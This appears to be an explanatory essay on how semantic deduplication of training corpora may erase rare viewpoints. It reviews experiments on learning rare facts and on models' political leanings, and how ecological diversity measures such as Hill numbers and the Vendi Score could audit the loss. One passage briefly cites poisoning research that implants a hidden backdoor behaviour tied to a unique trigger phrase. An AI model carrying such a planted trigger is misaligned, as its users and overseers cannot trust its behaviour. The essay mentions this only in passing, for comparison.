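A model may still learn a view after documents expressing it are deleted, and it may not learn the view even if they are kept. Experiments with facts show that a model usually needs to see a rare fact in many documents, preferably in varied wording, before it can recall it. Comparable experiments on viewpoints are lacking, so these findings apply to opinions only to the extent that models learn viewpoints the way they learn facts.

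### When a paraphrase works like a copy

The case for deleting paraphrases is that a capable model learns little from them. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing gradients. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, each describing how training on the document would change that parameter. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction, training on the second mostly repeats the effect of training on the first.

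The researchers took 1,000 English web pages and altered them by swapping characters, dropping words, capitalising every other letter, or translating them into Chinese, French or German. They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered versions, and between those of unrelated English pages. In small models, several kinds of altered page were no more similar to their originals than unrelated English pages were to each other, because language and capitalisation dominated the gradients. In more capable models, altered pages were consistently more similar to their originals than unrelated pages were to each other. The same change happened during training, and took fewer steps in larger models.

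If a large model treats a translation almost like a copy, deleting one should have little effect on the model. But unrelated pages are an easy comparison. Two articles for and against the old-town car ban share a language, a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients may also be similar. Testing this would mean comparing an article's gradient with those of a paraphrase, an article that reaches the same conclusion for other reasons, and an article on the opposite side. Kazdan and colleagues made none of these comparisons, so their result applies to translations and surface changes and doesn't establish how models treat articles that disagree.

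### Close neighbours in a growing corpus

The team also used EmbeddingGemma to embed 192 million pages from an already deduplicated corpus. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and found each page's nearest neighbour within its sample. Neighbours always get closer as a sample grows, because there are more candidates. The distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate up to about a million pages, but much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written pages, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that sample size.

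A fixed similarity threshold tends to delete a larger share of a big corpus than of a small sample from it. An essay with no match at a similarity of 0.93 among a million pages could have several among 100 million. SemDeDup's clusters don't prevent this, because each one also grows with the corpus unless the developer adds more clusters. A developer who tests a threshold on a small sample could therefore underestimate how many distinct opinions the full run will delete.

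### Effective sample size

Kazdan and colleagues combine these two findings in a formula. Suppose a developer trains a model on n documents that express K equally common meanings. Let ρ (rho) be the typical similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. The effective sample size is the number of completely independent documents that would provide an equally strong training signal:

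effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, each meaning appears in about ten documents. If ρ is 0.5 for a more capable model, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 6, and the effective sample size is about 1.7 million. If ρ is 0.1 for a less capable model, the denominator is 2 and the effective sample size is 5 million, so the more capable model gets less independent information from the same text.

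Adding paraphrases soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed K/ρ (2 million in the first case), however many paraphrases the developer adds. Adding documents with new meanings raises that limit. This is a reason to delete paraphrases but keep any document that adds a new meaning.

However, the formula is a poor guide to rare viewpoints. When some meanings are more common than others, the researchers replace K with an effective number that gives common meanings most of the weight, so losing a meaning that appears in a handful of documents hardly changes it. The formula also treats any two documents as having either the same meaning or unrelated ones. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that documents can share a broad meaning, such as a topic, and differ in detail, but the formula has no term for this partial overlap, which is typical of a debate.

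The researchers also trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text drawn, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Repetition from small pools barely affected the smallest models but made larger ones progressively worse at predicting new text. The repeats were exact copies, which the researchers call a pessimistic substitute for semantic duplication, because training models large enough to recognise paraphrases was too expensive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deleting paraphrases would help larger models, or what they would forget as a result.

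### Rare facts need many documents

A model can predict text better on average and still lose rare knowledge. Frauen and colleagues say that deduplication may change how often facts appear, and this frequency strongly affects what models remember.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked contained relevant information.

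To test whether the documents caused the difference, they chose questions with anywhere from few to many matching documents in C4, deleted those documents and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many matching documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the model trained on the full corpus could seldom answer those either.

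This second result complicates any test of deduplication, because a small model might fail to learn a rare viewpoint from a few documents when a larger model might succeed. A researcher who compared two small models, one trained with the viewpoint in the corpus and one trained after it was deleted, might therefore find no difference and mistakenly conclude that the deletion was harmless.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the corpus predicts whether a model recalls it, both across and within languages. This relationship appears early in pretraining and strengthens as training continues.

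### Varied wording

Variation in the documents' wording matters as well as their number. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, repeated hundreds of times, a model could reproduce the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

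Even reordering the sentences helped. Models trained on the same six sentences in five random orders answered 70% of questions, compared with 4.4% for one random order. A semantic deduplication program would probably treat all five versions as duplicates and keep one, removing the variety that allowed the models to use what they had memorised.

This doesn't contradict the gradient experiment. A paraphrase may change a large model in nearly the same way as the original. That repetition is wasted if the model has already learned the idea, but otherwise several changes in the same direction may be necessary for the model to learn it. Deleting paraphrases should therefore do the least harm when thousands of documents make the same point and the most when only a few do. SemDeDup applies the same threshold in both cases.

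Varied writing about common subjects can partly make up for a lack of variety in writing about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the invented people several biographies, accuracy also rose substantially for people who had just one. A model trained on a wide range of political argument may likewise learn more from a single unusual essay than a model trained on uniform text would. This extrapolates from birth dates and employers to opinions, and nobody seems to have tested it.

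### Number of documents or share of the corpus?

Deduplication can raise a rare view's share of the corpus without adding documents that express it. Experiments show that both the share and the number of such documents matter, so the model can benefit from the larger share.

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a model stores about invented people. The model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. They then added irrelevant text until it made up seven eighths of the total, without changing how often each useful fact appeared. The amount stored fell by a factor of 20 at 100 appearances, 3 at 300 and 1.3 at 1,000. A low share of the training text therefore did the most damage to facts that were already rare, and enough repetition largely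 made up for it.

The biographies' share of the training text had an even larger effect in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 1.28 million invented biographies. The model recalled about 80% of the facts when biographies made up 40% of the text and each appeared about 100 times, but almost none when they made up 20% and each appeared about 200 times. A smaller model, trained on fewer biographies at the same 20% share, still failed after each had appeared about 3,000 times.

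Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Training favours whatever improves predictions most for the capacity it takes up. A fact that makes up a tiny share of the text improves predictions very little, so the model uses its capacity for something else. Larger models have more capacity, so they can learn facts that make up a smaller share of the text.

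As one remedy, the team dropped some of the biographies at random so that the others could appear more often, and models then memorised more in total. If viewpoints behave the same way, a small model might learn more minority viewpoints from a corpus that repeats some of them often than from one that mentions each once. The developer would then have to choose which ones to repeat.

Other experiments suggest that a tiny share can be enough. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted paraphrased texts while a 1-billion-parameter model was training, adjusting the number until the model had acquired a piece of invented knowledge. These texts totalled 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. That figure isn't a minimum, because the program followed a target throughout training and didn't search for the smallest effective amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant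 Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that roughly the same number of documents could implant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes.

Competition from other documents may explain part of the difference. An attacker can attach a hidden behaviour to a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text trains the model to respond differently. A minority viewpoint on a car ban has to compete, because most documents on the same question give another answer. The number of documents supporting the viewpoint may then largely determine whether a model learns it at all, while their share of all documents on the question affects how often the model expresses it.

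### Knowing a view and voicing it

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, come closest to testing this kind of competition, although they study conflicting facts rather than opinions. They collected 1,094 questions with conflicting answers on different web pages. For example, some pages date Mother Teresa's birth to August 26, 1910, and others to August 27. They asked 32 models these questions without access to sources and checked whether each answer included both accounts.

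The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. For the other 2.4%, it gave neither account or added a wrong answer. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that models might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively, which now looks far too pessimistic. Today's strongest models can usually recall something about an obscure subject, but they often leave out the second account.

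Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus and compared these counts with the models' answers. When many documents supported the more common account, models tended to fail less often and give more one-sided answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of documents supporting the rarer account was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of complete answers. Models also tended to leave out the rarer account more often when the more common one outnumbered it by a wider margin.

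If these associations are causal, deduplication both helps and hurts the minority account. Deleting copies of the majority account reduces its lead, but deleting paraphrases of the minority account removes the documents that matter most for including it. The counts come from one public corpus and only approximate what is in each model's own training data.

A model may have learned an account that it leaves out of an answer. When the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its share of complete answers rose by 14 points. Reasoning added nothing to what the model had learned, so it must already have learned some of the accounts it had been leaving out. In two small models, reasoning lowered the share by less than a point. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a model reasoned that one account was the consensus and dropped the other.

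Tests of deduplication should distinguish between three abilities. A model can state a viewpoint if it gives the right reasons when someone asks why disabled residents might oppose a car ban. It voices the viewpoint if it mentions those reasons when someone asks only about the ban. It favours the viewpoint if it opposes the ban for those reasons when it has to choose. If a model passed the first test but failed the other two, a researcher who knew what to ask for could still get the argument, but most users would never encounter it.

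### Does a model favour what its corpus favours?

Research on political opinions mostly measures which positions a model favours. Ceron and colleagues, who found similar political leanings in all four corpora they compared, also measured the models' positions. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and instructions. They then scored each model on eight policies, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

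The researchers could compare Olmo 3 with its data at several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how many of the sampled documents leaned left or right, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, and how closely the model's positions matched those in the data.

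| Stage of training | Documents that lean left or right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Final part of pretraining | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.3% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The match was already close after pretraining. But each correlation is based on only eight policies, so the differences between stages are well within the margin of error. The correlations also can't show that a model learned its positions from its own corpus, because the four pretraining corpora are so similar that a model trained on one would probably match the others almost as well.

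According to Ceron and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similarly strong correlation between training data and models' positions on issues that had come before the US Supreme Court. Evidence from experiments is scarcer. Ceron and colleagues cite several studies that tried to steer models towards particular politics, including *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). Together, these studies found that deliberate training could shift a model's leaning slightly. Waight and colleagues' experiment on Chinese state media also showed that adding text can change a model's answers. None of these studies deleted a rare viewpoint and retrained the model.

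Like the corpus scores, a model's score on a policy can stay almost unchanged even when one of the reasons for opposing the policy disappears from the model's answers.

### What post-training can change

In Olmo 3, post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, mostly reinforced the balance of opinion in the corpus, though in principle it could have overridden it. The fine-tuning data supported or opposed the same policies as the pretraining data, significantly more strongly on five of the eight. The model's positions kept the same direction throughout. Because the two stages favored the same positions, we can't tell from this model which would have more influence if they conflicted.

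Law and order was a partial exception. The preference data had a clearer position on it than most of the other datasets, but the model trained on that data still had only a very weak position. This suggests that a model doesn't simply adopt the most common position in its latest training data, although one policy in one model is limited evidence.

Ceron and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues (2026) for the finding that steering a model's politics in one language also affects its positions in others. A developer who does most post-training in English could therefore weaken a view the model learned from text in a smaller language, even if deduplication removed none of that text.

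Restoring a view that the corpus barely contained is probably harder than changing which view a model favours. In the Allen-Zhu and Li experiment with one biography per person, fine-tuning on questions about half the people didn't teach the models to answer questions about the rest, whatever the model size or settings. The models contained the information, but fine-tuning didn't enable them to use it in answers. Including the questions about the first half in pretraining worked far better, and the model then answered 86.6% of questions about the rest correctly. A developer can still add new documents about a neglected viewpoint during post-training, but only after noticing that the viewpoint is missing.

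A model can sometimes infer a missing viewpoint from other knowledge, which it can't do with a birth date. A model that has learned about wheelchairs, bus routes and steep streets may infer that a car ban could strand some residents, even if deduplication removed every document making that argument. It is much less likely to reconstruct an objection that depends on a particular community's history, scripture or experience. Deleting the last document that contains such an objection could also remove the knowledge needed to infer it.

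## Which ecological measures notice the loss of a rare view?

A plain count of the views is the only common ecological measure that is certain to fall when deduplication removes a rare view entirely. Measures that also reflect how evenly documents are spread across views can rise despite the loss, because deduplication removes documents from the majority view too. Measures based on embeddings may also score opposing texts as almost identical.

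### Why ecologists settled on Hill numbers

Ecologists have long tried to describe a community of plants or animals with a single number, and for decades they disagreed about which one. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) recounts that they proposed dozens of indices, and that in 1971 one ecologist complained that species diversity had become a "nonconcept". Agreement later grew around Hill numbers, a family of measures that Mark Hill published in 1973. Language researchers have not yet reached similar agreement. In 188 papers that measured some kind of diversity, Estève and colleagues found about 80 measures under more than 100 names.

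Ecologists disagreed partly about how much rare species should count. In *Entropy and diversity*, a book on the mathematics of the subject, Leinster (2020) gives the example of great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of all great apes are human. Someone who cares which species exist would answer eight, and someone who cares what most apes are would answer about one. Both answers are Hill numbers, with different settings of a parameter called the order, or q:

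Hill number of order q = (p_1^q + p_2^q + p_3^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

Here p_i is the share of kind i, and the sum includes only kinds that are present. At order 0 every kind contributes 1, however rare it is, so the result is the number of kinds, or richness. At order 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, which weights each kind by its share. At order 2 the result is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. According to *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition*, this version strongly discounts rare species. (The effective number of meanings in Kazdan and colleagues' formula for training data is a Hill number of order 2.)

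The sum of squared shares is the probability that two documents drawn at random with replacement express the same view. In the old-town corpus, where four views make up 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the documents, that probability is 0.817. The Hill number of order 2 is the reciprocal, 1.22. By this measure, the corpus is as diverse as one with 1.22 equally common views, which is why ecologists call the result an effective number.

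### The replication principle

Under the replication principle, pooling two collections that have the same pattern of shares but no kinds in common should double the diversity (van Dam, 2019, *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*). Hill numbers of every order obey this principle. If a developer added 1,000 documents about closing a library, with four new views in the same proportions as the old-town views, the order-1 Hill number would rise from 1.47 to 2.94.

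Older indices don't behave this way, so changes in them are hard to interpret. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 equally common views and a program deletes 900 of them. Every Hill number falls by 90%. Shannon entropy falls by only a third, and the Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that two random documents express different views, falls by less than 1%. Jost therefore argues in *Entropy and diversity* (an article with the same title as Leinster's book) that such indices are not diversities and that researchers should convert them to effective numbers.

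Developers of language models still tend to report raw entropy. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), about a French language model, uses entropy because its properties are well understood and ecologists rely on it. Li and colleagues at Meituan published theme entropies for CuraWeb, which can be converted to effective numbers of themes. Semantic deduplication lowered the effective number only from 21.5 to 21.4, out of 26 themes. The later steps, which select documents mainly for their value, lowered it to 19.6.

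A proof by Leinster also supports using Hill numbers. It shows that they are the only measures that meet a list of reasonable requirements, as long as different kinds have nothing in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) lists the requirements. For example, a population with N equally common kinds should score N, and the order of the kinds shouldn't affect the score.

The proof doesn't establish which order to use. Estève and colleagues cite the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, who argues that the reason for valuing diversity should determine how people measure it. Order 0 suits someone who wants every view to remain available, and order 2 suits someone who worries that one view dominates.

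### Higher diversity with a view missing

The table gives Hill numbers for the old-town corpus before deduplication and in the three hypothetical cases from earlier.

| Corpus | Order 0 | Order 0.5 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 4 | 2.03 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Only copies within views deleted | 4 | 2.56 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| The same, but D was one text posted five times | 4 | 2.38 | 1.85 | 1.51 |
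| Rare views absorbed | 3 | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.42 |

In the last row, the program has removed view D (ban only tourist coaches) and most of view C (disabled residents need cars). Richness falls from 4 to 3, but the order 1 measure rises by 14% and the order 2 measure by 16%. Both rise because the majority's share drops from 90% to 82%, which affects them far more than the loss of view D, which had only a 0.5% share.

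An auditor who reported only order 1 or order 2 would conclude that the corpus had become more diverse. In one sense it has, because a random document is now less likely to support the ban, but that doesn't show whether any view has been lost.

Losing D hardly affects these measures, even when nothing else changes. Deleting its five documents would lower order 1 from 1.47 to 1.43 and order 2 from 1.22 to 1.21. Deleting all 900 documents in favour of the ban would raise order 1 to 1.85 and order 2 to 1.50, even though it would remove the most common view.

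The same split occurs in real text. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on text it had generated. After nine rounds, a 13,000-word sample contained 24% fewer different words than a sample from the original model. But its order-2 entropy was 0.91 bits higher, so its order-2 Hill number was 88% higher. The model had stopped using many rare words while relying less on the most common ones. This experiment concerns words and self-training, so it shows only that the two measures can diverge sharply outside invented examples.

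In a milder case, the number of distinct word sequences in CuraWeb's samples of 50 million documents fell by 3% after semantic deduplication, from 4.89 million to 4.73 million. The total number of sequences fell by more, so the ratio of distinct to total sequences rose by 5%. Li and colleagues treat the higher ratio as a gain in lexical diversity. The lower count doesn't prove harm, since a sample with less text would contain fewer distinct sequences anyway.

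### Profiles and survival rates

One remedy is to plot the Hill number at many orders as a curve, called a diversity profile. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, recommend comparing communities this way instead of by any single statistic. Deleting only copies raises the old-town profile at every order above 0. When the program absorbs rare views, the new profile starts below the old one, crosses it just below order 0.5 and stays above it at higher orders.

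An auditor could choose an order within a published recommended range and still miss the loss of rare views. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. When rare views are absorbed in the old-town corpus, the diversity score at order 0.1 falls from 3.40 to 2.73, but the score at order 0.5 rises slightly, from 2.03 to 2.04.

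Crossing profiles are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the corpus has become worse. Srivastava found that no single order reliably showed whether a model's predictions had deteriorated. Fine-tuning on human-written text could also reduce the number of different words and raise diversity at order 2 while the model's predictions improved.

A profile also doesn't show which count belongs to which view. If the counts for B (80) and D (5) were swapped, every Hill number would stay the same. Order 0 changes only when a view disappears completely, so C could shrink from 15 documents to 1 without affecting it.

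An auditor therefore also needs each view's survival rate. When rare views are absorbed, B keeps 75% of its documents, A and C keep 33%, and D keeps none, compared with 36.5% for the whole corpus. These rates show which views now make up a smaller share of the corpus, which no single diversity score can do.

An argument that appears in only a few documents can also disappear by chance. Deleting 63.5% of the corpus at random would remove all five of D's documents about 10% of the time. The loss would be just as complete, so D's absence alone is weak evidence that the embedding mistook D for something else. Comparing the deleted documents with the ones they supposedly duplicated would provide better evidence.

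An overall diversity score can hide an imbalance between sources. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the order-1 Hill number of factual claims in chatbot answers from 27 models on 155 topics. Diversity generally rose with newer models. But when the researchers compared claims about eight countries with Wikipedia, the English-language articles were significantly better represented than the local-language ones for five countries, and the reverse was never true. This imbalance appeared only when they examined countries separately.

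### Measuring turnover

Ecologists also measure how much the species in two communities differ, which they call turnover or beta diversity. The version van Dam describes divides the diversity of the pooled communities by the average diversity of the individual communities. For two communities of equal weight, the result is 1 if each species has the same share in both and 2 if they have no species in common.

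An auditor could treat the corpus before and after deduplication as two such communities. At order 1, turnover is 1.010 when rare views are absorbed (a pooled diversity of 1.587 divided by an average of 1.571) and 1.012 when the program deletes only copies, so the harmless case looks like the slightly bigger change. Order 0 distinguishes the two cases. Turnover is 1.14 when rare views are absorbed, because the pool has four views and the average is 3.5, and exactly 1 when only copies are deleted.

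Deduplication only removes documents, so a one-way comparison is simpler. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) extracted opinions from chatbots' answers to 100 open-ended questions, grouped similar ones into clusters, and calculated the share of clusters in one set of answers that had no close match in another. If each old-town view were a cluster, 25% of the clusters in the original corpus would have no close match in the corpus that lost D.

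Such a figure also needs a baseline. When Yao split answers produced under identical conditions into two random halves, about 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. An auditor working with billions of documents has to compare samples, and could therefore find 25% of views "missing" when nothing had been lost. Yao subtracts the baseline before reporting differences.

Turnover can also vary within a corpus. *How to partition diversity* (2014) argues for breaking down measures of a whole community into values for each part. For web text, the parts could be languages, websites or topics. Deduplication might remove half the views on one local dispute and leave those on most other subjects untouched. An average over the whole corpus would barely reflect that loss.

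### Taking similarity into account

Hill numbers treat all kinds as equally different from one another. Leinster and Cobbold object that a community of six barnacle species then scores the same as one of six dramatically different species. They add a table of similarities, Z, in which each entry runs from 0 for two species with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones:

diversity of order q = (sum of p_i × (Zp)_i^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

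The term (Zp)_i, which Leinster and Cobbold call the ordinariness of kind i, is the average similarity between kind i and a randomly chosen member of the community. It equals the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share times its similarity to kind i. A rare kind that resembles a common one is ordinary and adds little to the total diversity. If all similarities between different kinds are 0, the diversity formula gives the usual Hill number.

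This is a sensible way to handle barnacles, but it makes the audit depend on where the similarities come from. Suppose an embedding model gives every pair of old-town views a similarity of 0.95. When rare views are absorbed, diversity of order 0 rises from 1.009 to 1.015. As a plain count, order 0 fell when D was lost, but it doesn't fall when the similarity scores treat all four views as nearly the same.

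The auditor could instead score two views 0.5 if they share a stance but give different reasons, and 0 if their stances differ. B and C both oppose the ban, so they score 0.5. Every other pair scores 0 if D counts as a separate stance. Diversity of order 0 then falls from 3.19 to 2.10 when rare views are absorbed, and rises slightly, to 3.22, when the program deletes only copies. The formula works well here because the scores reflect human judgements that the embedding did not capture.

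Researchers have taken similarities from sources other than embeddings. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) measured which Vienna landmarks appeared in generated images. They based the similarities between landmarks on links in Wikidata, where two churches are closer to each other than either is to the opera house. To build an equivalent database of arguments, someone would have to map how positions and reasons relate on each question.

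### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score avoids the need to sort documents into kinds. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with n items and a table K containing the similarity of every pair, including a similarity of 1 between each item and itself. They divide the table by n and calculate its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the collection's variation is divided among independent directions. The eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2 and so on add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the order-1 Hill number:

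Vendi Score = exp(−(λ_1 ln λ_1 + λ_2 ln λ_2 + …))

The score is n when all n items are completely different and 1 when they are all identical. For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

Suppose two articles on opposite sides of the car ban have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025, so the score is 1.12, even though there are two stances. If deduplication deleted one of the articles, the score would fall by 11%, to 1, although half of the stances would be lost.

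The Vendi Score can even rate a sentence and its paraphrase as more diverse than the sentence and its negation. Suppose a sentence has a similarity of 0.95 to its negation and 0.85 to its paraphrase, both within the ranges Cao found for the polar-bear example. The sentence and its negation would score 1.12, while the sentence and its paraphrase would score 1.31.

An audit that uses the same embedding model as the deduplication program is close to circular. If the model rates two opposing texts as duplicates, the program deletes one and the audit shows little loss. A different embedding model helps only if it separates opposing views better.

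Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to other orders because the order-1 score can fail to reflect rare kinds. In one of their examples, the order-1 score was about 3 for a collection with four kinds, one of them very rare. Lowering the order doesn't solve the problem with stance, because low orders give more weight to every small difference, including differences in wording. At order 0.1, the opposing articles would score 1.79 instead of 1.12, but the sentence and its paraphrase would score 1.88.

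### How well embedding-based scores work on text

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of such measures, compared 21 of them on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each series of five sets varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how different the topics were. Measures were scored on how correctly they ranked the five sets, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, averaged 0.88. No measure ranked the sets consistently well on all three aspects, which is a reason for some caution in using them.

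These tasks were easier than detecting a lost viewpoint. The number of topics rose in steps of ten, from 10 to 50, and the topics in each set were equally common. The test also varied topic, which embeddings capture well. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding trained to represent writing style, the measures could no longer track topic diversity. They advise users to confirm that an embedding captures the kind of diversity they care about, which for viewpoints would mean testing it on texts with opposing views.

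A more basic objection to scores built from pairs is that they can miss differences in how many distinct reasons a set of essays contains. Van Dam's example involves industries that employ different occupations, but it works equally well for essays. Suppose three essays each give three reasons. If all three share one reason, they contain seven different reasons in total. If each pair shares a different reason, they contain six. In both cases, any two essays share one of their five distinct reasons, so every pair has a similarity of 1/5. A measure calculated only from those similarities, such as the Vendi Score, gives both sets the same result, while counting the reasons directly would show the difference.

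Ecologists agree on Hill numbers, but not on measures of this kind. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) reviewed existing measures and found that none had all three properties they considered necessary: monotonicity, uniqueness and continuity. They constructed two measures that did, but both are too slow to compute in practice.

### What plays the part of a species?

Calculating a Hill number requires first deciding what counts as a kind. The table shows how this decision changes the result when rare views are absorbed. For the finer list of arguments, suppose C's fifteen documents make three points: nine say some residents can't walk from a distant car park, four say carers need to visit by car, and two concern deliveries of medical equipment. Suppose also that the five documents that survive deduplication all make the first point.

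| How the auditor sorts documents | Kinds before | Kinds after | Order 1 before | Order 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| For or against the ban, with D counted as against | 2 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| By the four views | 4 | 3 | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| By six finer arguments | 6 | 3 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Every document separately | 1,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 365 |

The same deletions remove none, a quarter or half of the kinds, depending on which list of kinds is used. Sorting documents by topic or by two stances completely hides the loss of D, while treating every document as its own kind counts even the deletion of an exact copy as a loss. A finer list isn't always better, because readers will agree less often about which kind a document belongs to.

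Sorting by value would produce different groups from these categories. One resident might oppose the ban because disabled neighbours need cars, while another supports it because wheelchair users need clear streets. Both appeal to access for disabled people, so an auditor who counted values would group their essays together and might find no loss if only the supporter's survived. That result would be right if the auditor wanted to know whether a model will learn that access matters, but not if they wanted to know whether it will learn this objection to the ban. The unit closest to a viewpoint, as defined here, is a stance together with its reasons.

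Ecologists also have to choose what to count. *Diversity from genes to ecosystems* applies effective numbers to alleles, the variants of a gene, as well as to species. Microbiologists often can't tell where to divide one species from another, so they group DNA sequences with clustering algorithms that Leinster describes as somewhat arbitrary. A corpus is more like a sample of microbes than a forest of birds, because its kinds depend partly on the method used to group them.

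Yao's software extracts statements that someone could agree or disagree with, then clusters their embeddings at a similarity threshold of 0.65. People who checked 398 extracted opinions judged 98.2% of them accurate, so the extraction works well. The clustering is more doubtful, because a threshold that loose could easily put an opinion and its denial in the same cluster.

Wright and colleagues instead group two claims only if each implies the other. They use embeddings to find the six most similar claims, then use a model trained to recognise implication to decide which belong together. "The ban will hurt shops" and "the ban won't hurt shops" don't imply each other, so the method should keep them apart even if their embeddings are close. The method has the opposite weakness, because it separates claims that overlap without being equivalent. According to an automated check, about 14% of the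 ungrouped claims examined should have joined a group.

This second method fits viewpoints better, but it is expensive. The study needed about 744 million comparisons for 70 million claims, which the researchers estimate would have cost around $44,640 with GPT-5. A pretraining corpus is far larger, so an audit would have to use samples or focus on selected questions, and then estimate how many views the sample missed.

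### Where the comparison with living things fails

An animal belongs to one species, but a document can argue for two views and quote a third to reject it. An auditor can count separate arguments instead of documents, as Wright and colleagues do with claims, but a long essay then influences the result more than a short one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that Hill numbers assume independent, well-defined types, and that results for data sets with different numbers of types can mislead.

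*Metric Hub* also points out that Hill numbers reward an even distribution, which may not be desirable. At every order above 0, the score is highest when all views have equal shares. On a question with overwhelming evidence on one side, a developer could raise the score by adding false claims until they were as common as the true ones. Hill numbers are therefore more useful for checking what a deletion step changed than for setting a target for the corpus.

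Abundance also means something different for articles than for birds, because five copies of an article contain only one text. Deleting four copies leaves richness unchanged, even though a model may not learn the view from the one that remains.

Extinction is usually permanent, but a view lost to deduplication can often be recovered because the process rarely destroys the original data. If the developer has kept the raw crawl, an auditor who discovers the loss can put the view's documents back before training begins.

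## How many viewpoints does an audit miss?

A random sample of a web corpus misses most of the rare viewpoints unless it is very large. Ecologists can estimate how many kinds a sample has missed, but the estimate is usually only a minimum. It also depends heavily on the number of kinds seen just once, so a few labelling mistakes can make it several times larger.

### How large does the sample need to be?

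Suppose one document in 100,000 expresses a particular view. A random sample of n documents includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

If one document in 100,000 expresses a view, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300,000. Such a view would still appear in about 64,000 of the 6.42 billion documents that CuraWeb contained after semantic deduplication. For a view expressed in only 200 of those documents, a 95% chance would require a sample of about 96 million.

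Measuring a survival rate takes an even larger sample, because 300,000 documents would contain only three of the view's documents on average. An auditor needs roughly 100 such documents, and therefore a sample of 10 million, to estimate the view's share to within about 20%. Even if a sample of 300,000 contains none, the view may not be gone, since its share could still be as high as one in 100,000.

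An audit can find rare views more easily if it samples only documents about one question. In the old-town corpus, 5 of the 1,000 documents express view D (ban only tourist coaches), so a sample of 200 has a 67% chance of including it. But the search that selects the documents can miss views. A disability group's page about reaching the old town might never mention a ban, so a keyword search could overlook it.

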